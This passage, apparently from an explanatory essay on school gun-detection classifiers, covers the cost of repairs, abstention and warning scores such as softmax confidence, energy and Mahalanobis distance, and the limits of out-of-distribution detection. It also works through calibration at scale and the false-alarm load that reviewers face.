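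Developers can look for this damage during fine-tuning by testing saved versions of the model on unusual pictures unrelated to the new task. Li and colleagues ran a similar check after training on the ORIC questions. The model's score rose from 69.37 to 69.81 on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions and figures, and from 87.48 to 90.49 on AMBER, which covers objects, their attributes and relations. Neither result shows damage, but two tests can't rule it out. Retraining only the last layer avoids one source of the problem because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

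### What a repair costs

Kirichenko and colleagues can train a new last layer on 1.2 million training pictures in minutes on a single graphics processor, once the network has computed the pictures' features. Group DRO adds less than 5 per cent to the time of an ordinary training run, although developers usually need several runs to find good settings. ORIC's training went through its 600 questions 15 times and generated 72,000 answers on four H100 processors.

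In Djolonga and colleagues' study, about ten times as much training compute removed 20 to 30 per cent of a large network's errors on most of the unusual tests. The new last layer removed 72 per cent of the errors on the worst Waterbirds group, using a tiny fraction of the original training compute. But Waterbirds has one known shortcut, which makes it well suited to a targeted repair. On Madras and Zemel's gist pictures, group DRO closed only 13 per cent of the gap to a perfect AUC. A larger model trained on more varied data may also help with settings that nobody thought to label.

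A larger model needs more computation for every frame, which matters for a system that processes an estimated 820 million frames a day. Replacing the last layer with a new one of the same size adds no computation per frame. Finding the rare pictures is often the most work in a repair. If one frame in 10,000 shows a student carrying an instrument, a vendor would have to search about a million frames to collect 100 examples, whereas photographing volunteers from the school band might take an afternoon.

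## Making a classifier recognise inputs it should not decide

A wrong label does harm when somebody acts on it. If a gun detector mistakes a clarinet for a rifle but also flags its answer as unreliable, a person can look at the picture before anyone calls the police, and the mistake wastes only a few seconds. A classifier abstains when it passes a case to a person or another system instead of deciding it. Abstention can limit the damage from failures that larger models and repairs don't fix, though it doesn't make the network more accurate.

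A system that abstains needs a warning score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. The system refers a case to a person when the score exceeds a threshold, and the best threshold depends on the costs of errors and checks. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 1,000 times as much as having a person check the picture. A check is then worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 1,000 if the person always corrects the error, or 1 in 500 if the person catches only half of the errors. The score must rank wrong answers above right ones even for kinds of failure that the designers had not seen when they chose the threshold.

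### Four warning scores

The simplest score is the network's highest softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) takes this as the network's confidence and treats low confidence as a warning. The score needs no extra computation because the network has already produced the probabilities.

Softmax discards some information, however. In the earlier example, the scores 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 gave "gun" 90 per cent, and so did −6.0, −8.5 and −9.5. The energy score, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists among the standard methods, keeps the overall level:

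$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The energy is −4.1 for the first set of scores and 5.9 for the second. The higher value indicates that the picture scored poorly for every label.

Other methods measure distance in feature space, using the numbers in the layer just before the final scores. For the Mahalanobis distance, developers compute the average $\mu_c$ of these numbers for each label $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how much they normally vary. The warning score for a picture with features $h$ is

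$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Suppose one feature normally varies by 2 and another by 0.5, independently of each other. A picture that is 2 away from the nearest average in the first feature scores 1, but a picture that is 2 away in the second scores 16, because a deviation of that size is much rarer there.

Developers can also train several networks separately and use their disagreement as the warning. If two networks each give "gun" 50 per cent, they agree that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives 99 per cent and the other 1, the average is again 50 per cent, but the reason is different. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures the uncertainty in a prediction, and it separates the two cases:

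$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average } H + \text{disagreement}$$

The left side is 0.69 in both cases. Disagreement accounts for none of it in the first case and 0.64 in the second. Five networks take about five times as much compute as one, both to train and to make each decision.

### Ranking ten answers

Suppose a classifier gives these ten answers, sorted by confidence. The last column shows the error rate if the system decides the case in that row and all those above it, and abstains on the rest.

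| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Error rate among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.95 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.93 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.90 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.85 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.75 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.70 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides. Passing the three least confident of ten cases to a person cuts the classifier's error rate from 30 to 14 per cent. Passing on the next four raises the error rate again, because the classifier's answers to them are all right. To catch the mistake made with 0.97 confidence, the system has to pass on eight of the ten cases.

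The AUC used earlier, in full the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), summarises this ranking without requiring a threshold. Here the curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. The answers in the table form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

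Hendrycks and Gimpel used the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10 to detect its mistakes, and obtained an AUROC of 0.93. The network's average confidence when wrong was 80 per cent, which is misleading if taken literally, but its confidence when right was usually higher still. They also caution that AUROC is a poor guide when errors are rare. Averaged over thresholds, only about 43 per cent of the answers flagged for low confidence were wrong, compared with the 5 per cent expected from random flagging.

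### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Researchers have often tested how well these scores separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should instead be judged by the errors it catches. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by telling it which inputs were unfamiliar, then measured how well it caught the errors of two networks on 27 test sets. Even when the unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the errors, because the networks also misclassified familiar pictures. It did worse on blurred, brightened or attacked pictures.

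Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can reject inputs that the classifier would get right. One network was still 80 per cent accurate on moderately brightened pictures. A detector that rejected all of these pictures would discard four right answers for every wrong one.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are particularly ill-suited to out-of-context pictures. Madras and Zemel define these pictures as having a low but nonzero probability under the training distribution, so a perfect detector should let them through. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes a related criticism of research in this area, which has largely looked for failures where the correct label is new. In most applications, classifiers also fail when the label is familiar and something else has changed.

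A distance score could miss such a picture, as the invented three-feature layer from the discussion of superposition shows. A clarinet with camouflage gave the stored numbers (0.6, 0.2), which are 0.45 from "rifle" at (1, 0) and 1.0 from "clarinet" at (0, 1). A half-hidden rifle might give (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 from "rifle", so a threshold that accepts it would also accept the clarinet as a rifle. Rejecting inputs with low confidence may work no better, since low confidence failed to pick out the misplaced objects in Acharya and colleagues' pasted pictures.

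Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual scores cannot reliably detect even truly unfamiliar inputs. Confidence measures how sure the network is about which of its labels applies, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them much the same features. The Mahalanobis distance, a type of feature distance, had an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

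The problem persisted in networks trained on ImageNet. Li, Lu and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures. Detectors using scores based on the network's outputs, including confidence and energy, still accepted over 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures on average across 14 models and several test sets. Choosing the most relevant features improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar pictures made the score worse on others.

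They also found weaknesses in the common remedies. Training a network to be uncertain on outliers reduced its accuracy by over 10 per cent on familiar objects with altered appearance, which could make out-of-context errors more frequent. Adding an "anything else" label worked only for things that resembled the outliers used in training. For example, a network trained to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice.

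More training data can even make the disagreement score worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. With enough training examples, all plausible networks make nearly the same predictions, including on some inputs unlike those examples. When Li, Lu and colleagues approximated many possible versions of a network's last layer, detection became worse as they added training data.

### When detection cannot be learned

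Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any method could detect all kinds of unfamiliar input. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the best possible error rate as the number of examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar training data alone is provably impossible in general when the two kinds of input can overlap. Suppose that a certain kind of picture makes up 10 per cent of familiar inputs and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 1 input in 100 is unfamiliar, the familiar pictures of this kind outnumber the unfamiliar ones by 33 to 1, and the detector should accept them. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the unfamiliar pictures outnumber the familiar ones by 3 to 1, and the detector should reject them. The training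 data are identical in both situations, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both. More compute doesn't help, because the training data lack the necessary information about unfamiliar inputs.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results for AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs, so the difficulty isn't only that this share is unknown. They also found cases where detection is impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap.

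In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough by itself to make detection learnable. They also gave a more encouraging result for cases where every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from all familiar ones. A detector can then accept an input only if it lies within that distance of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data often have helpful properties of this kind. A chest X-ray given to a classifier of holiday photographs probably meets the distance condition, but a clarinet held like a rifle may not if the training data include many pictures of people holding rifles.

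### Good enough for a stated use

Although these results rule out a universal detector, a school only needs to know which of its detector's answers are likely to be wrong, at a cost it can afford. Guérin and colleagues proposed this standard three years before Li, Lu and colleagues published their criticism. Li, Lu and colleagues count it as a failure when a score flags familiar photographs that contain several objects. By the earlier standard, that flag may be useful, because a classifier that can name only one of the objects is more likely to name the wrong one.

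Under this standard, a vendor has to state the task, the errors the score should catch and the share of cases people can review, then test the score on errors of that kind. A score's AUROC on new classes would not count for or against using it on out-of-context objects.

Combining scores may help where different failures need different warnings. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which studied classifiers for recordings of brain activity, found that a score from a generative model, which learns what ordinary recordings look like, detected unfamiliar recordings well. Softmax confidence was unsuitable for this but did reflect the classifier's uncertainty. The study therefore proposes using both, and sending a recording to an expert if either score flags it. Another possible score is the stability that Vilas and colleagues measured by running a model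 with and without an object's background, since it responds directly to the surroundings.

A vendor's test results also need checking. Developers often tune a detector on the same collection of outliers they use to report its performance. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tested detectors on collections not used to fit them, and much less of the reported gain remained on ImageNet. Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test that wrongly included a class from the training data among the unfamiliar ones. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91. Buyers of gun detectors may have fewer methods to choose from, since *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers designed most of these monitors for classifying whole images and very few for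 locating objects within them.

### What scale does to confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of its answers with 80 per cent confidence are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. In the ten-case table, the five most confident answers have an average confidence of 96 per cent and an accuracy of 80 per cent. The other five have an average confidence of 76 per cent and an accuracy of 60 per cent. Both gaps are about 16 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is too.

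In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) measured how this error changes with scale. They took 100 pretrained image models with 3 million to 600 million parameters, trained them further on pictures in some styles or from some sources, and tested them on pictures in a different style or from a different source. Larger models and those pretrained on more data were generally more accurate and better calibrated on the new pictures. Classification error and calibration error both fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

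On OfficeHome, a collection of household objects shown as photographs, clip art and artworks, a standard ResNet-50 was 62.7 per cent accurate. The best special training method raised that to 64.7 per cent, while a large vision transformer with ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent. The transformer also had a newer design and more pretraining data, so size doesn't explain the whole difference. Some designs benefited less than others, and the EfficientNet family did worse than expected from its ImageNet accuracy.

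These tests changed the style or source of the pictures but did not change the relation between an object and its surroundings. A classifier can also be well calibrated on average and still make confident mistakes in a rare group. The imaginary rifle detector described earlier was 97.4 per cent accurate overall but 60 per cent accurate on harmless people in camouflage. If it gave every answer a confidence of 97.4 per cent, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for warning of mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.5.

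Scale also improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but slowly. To estimate how well the best possible detector could do, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs by their final features, using examples of both. Even with the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a very large collection of web images, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult test. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because they used only a linear classifier and the final features. Practical detectors, which lack examples of the unfamiliar inputs, did considerably worse.

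Vision-language models can also express uncertainty in words, by stating a confidence or answering "I can't tell". Such a statement is another warning score and needs the same test. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong when it has to answer. With "I can't tell" as an option, it abstains on 40 of those 100 and on 45 of the other 900. It then decides 915 pictures and gets 60 wrong, so its error rate falls from 10 to 6.6 per cent, and a person has to look at the remaining 85. The tester needs both runs, because only the forced answers show which abstentions prevented a mistake.

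Rephrasing a question and asking the model again is a weaker check on unexpected objects, because it would not have flagged the ORIC questions that GPT-5 and the other leading models got wrong in every wording.

### Three false alarms a day

Rare errors add up when a system makes millions of decisions. Suppose that a school has 100 cameras, that its detector examines one frame per second from each for eight hours, and that it raises one false alarm per million frames:

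$$100 \times 28{,}800 = 2{,}880{,}000 \text{ frames a day}$$

The school gets about three false alarms a day, or about 520 in a school year of 180 days. At the same rate, the estimated 820 million frames a day from Baltimore County's cameras would produce about 820 false alarms a day.

This calculation counts frames, but errors come in bursts. If a clarinet stays in view for ten seconds and every frame triggers an alarm, the same error rate gives about one incident every three or four days. A vendor could require two consecutive alarms before alerting anyone. This would almost eliminate errors that occur independently in each frame, but it wouldn't prevent the clarinet alerts, because the clarinet looks much the same from one frame to the next.

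Suppose that a real gun appears on camera once in 1,000 school days. The reviewer who checks the alarms then sees about 2,900 false ones for every real one. If the reviewer passes 1 per cent of the false alarms on to the police, the police get about five false calls a year. To reduce that to one a year, the reviewer has to reject 99.8 per cent of false alarms, all of which show something that looked enough like a gun to fool the detector. The reviewer must also recognise the rare real gun after years of harmless pictures.

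Reviewing three alarms a day at ten seconds each takes half a minute. Abstention creates much more work when the score is also used to find guns that the detector missed, because every frame without an alarm must then be scored. If 1 in 1,000 of these frames is flagged, the reviewer gets 2,880 frames a day, which at ten seconds each fill the entire eight hours. At the threshold in Li, Lu and colleagues' tests, which rejects 5 per cent of familiar pictures, the school would need 50 reviewers.

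A school can't judge its reviewers by overall accuracy, because a reviewer who cancelled every alarm would be right about 99.97 per cent of the time. It has to mix staged pictures of guns and harmless objects into the alarms, then count how many guns each reviewer cancels and how many harmless objects they pass on. A reviewer would have to judge about 1,500 harmless pictures without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they pass on no more than 0.2 per cent of false alarms. Some of these drills should continue after the reviewer's decision, to test whether a cancellation reaches the person who would otherwise call the police.
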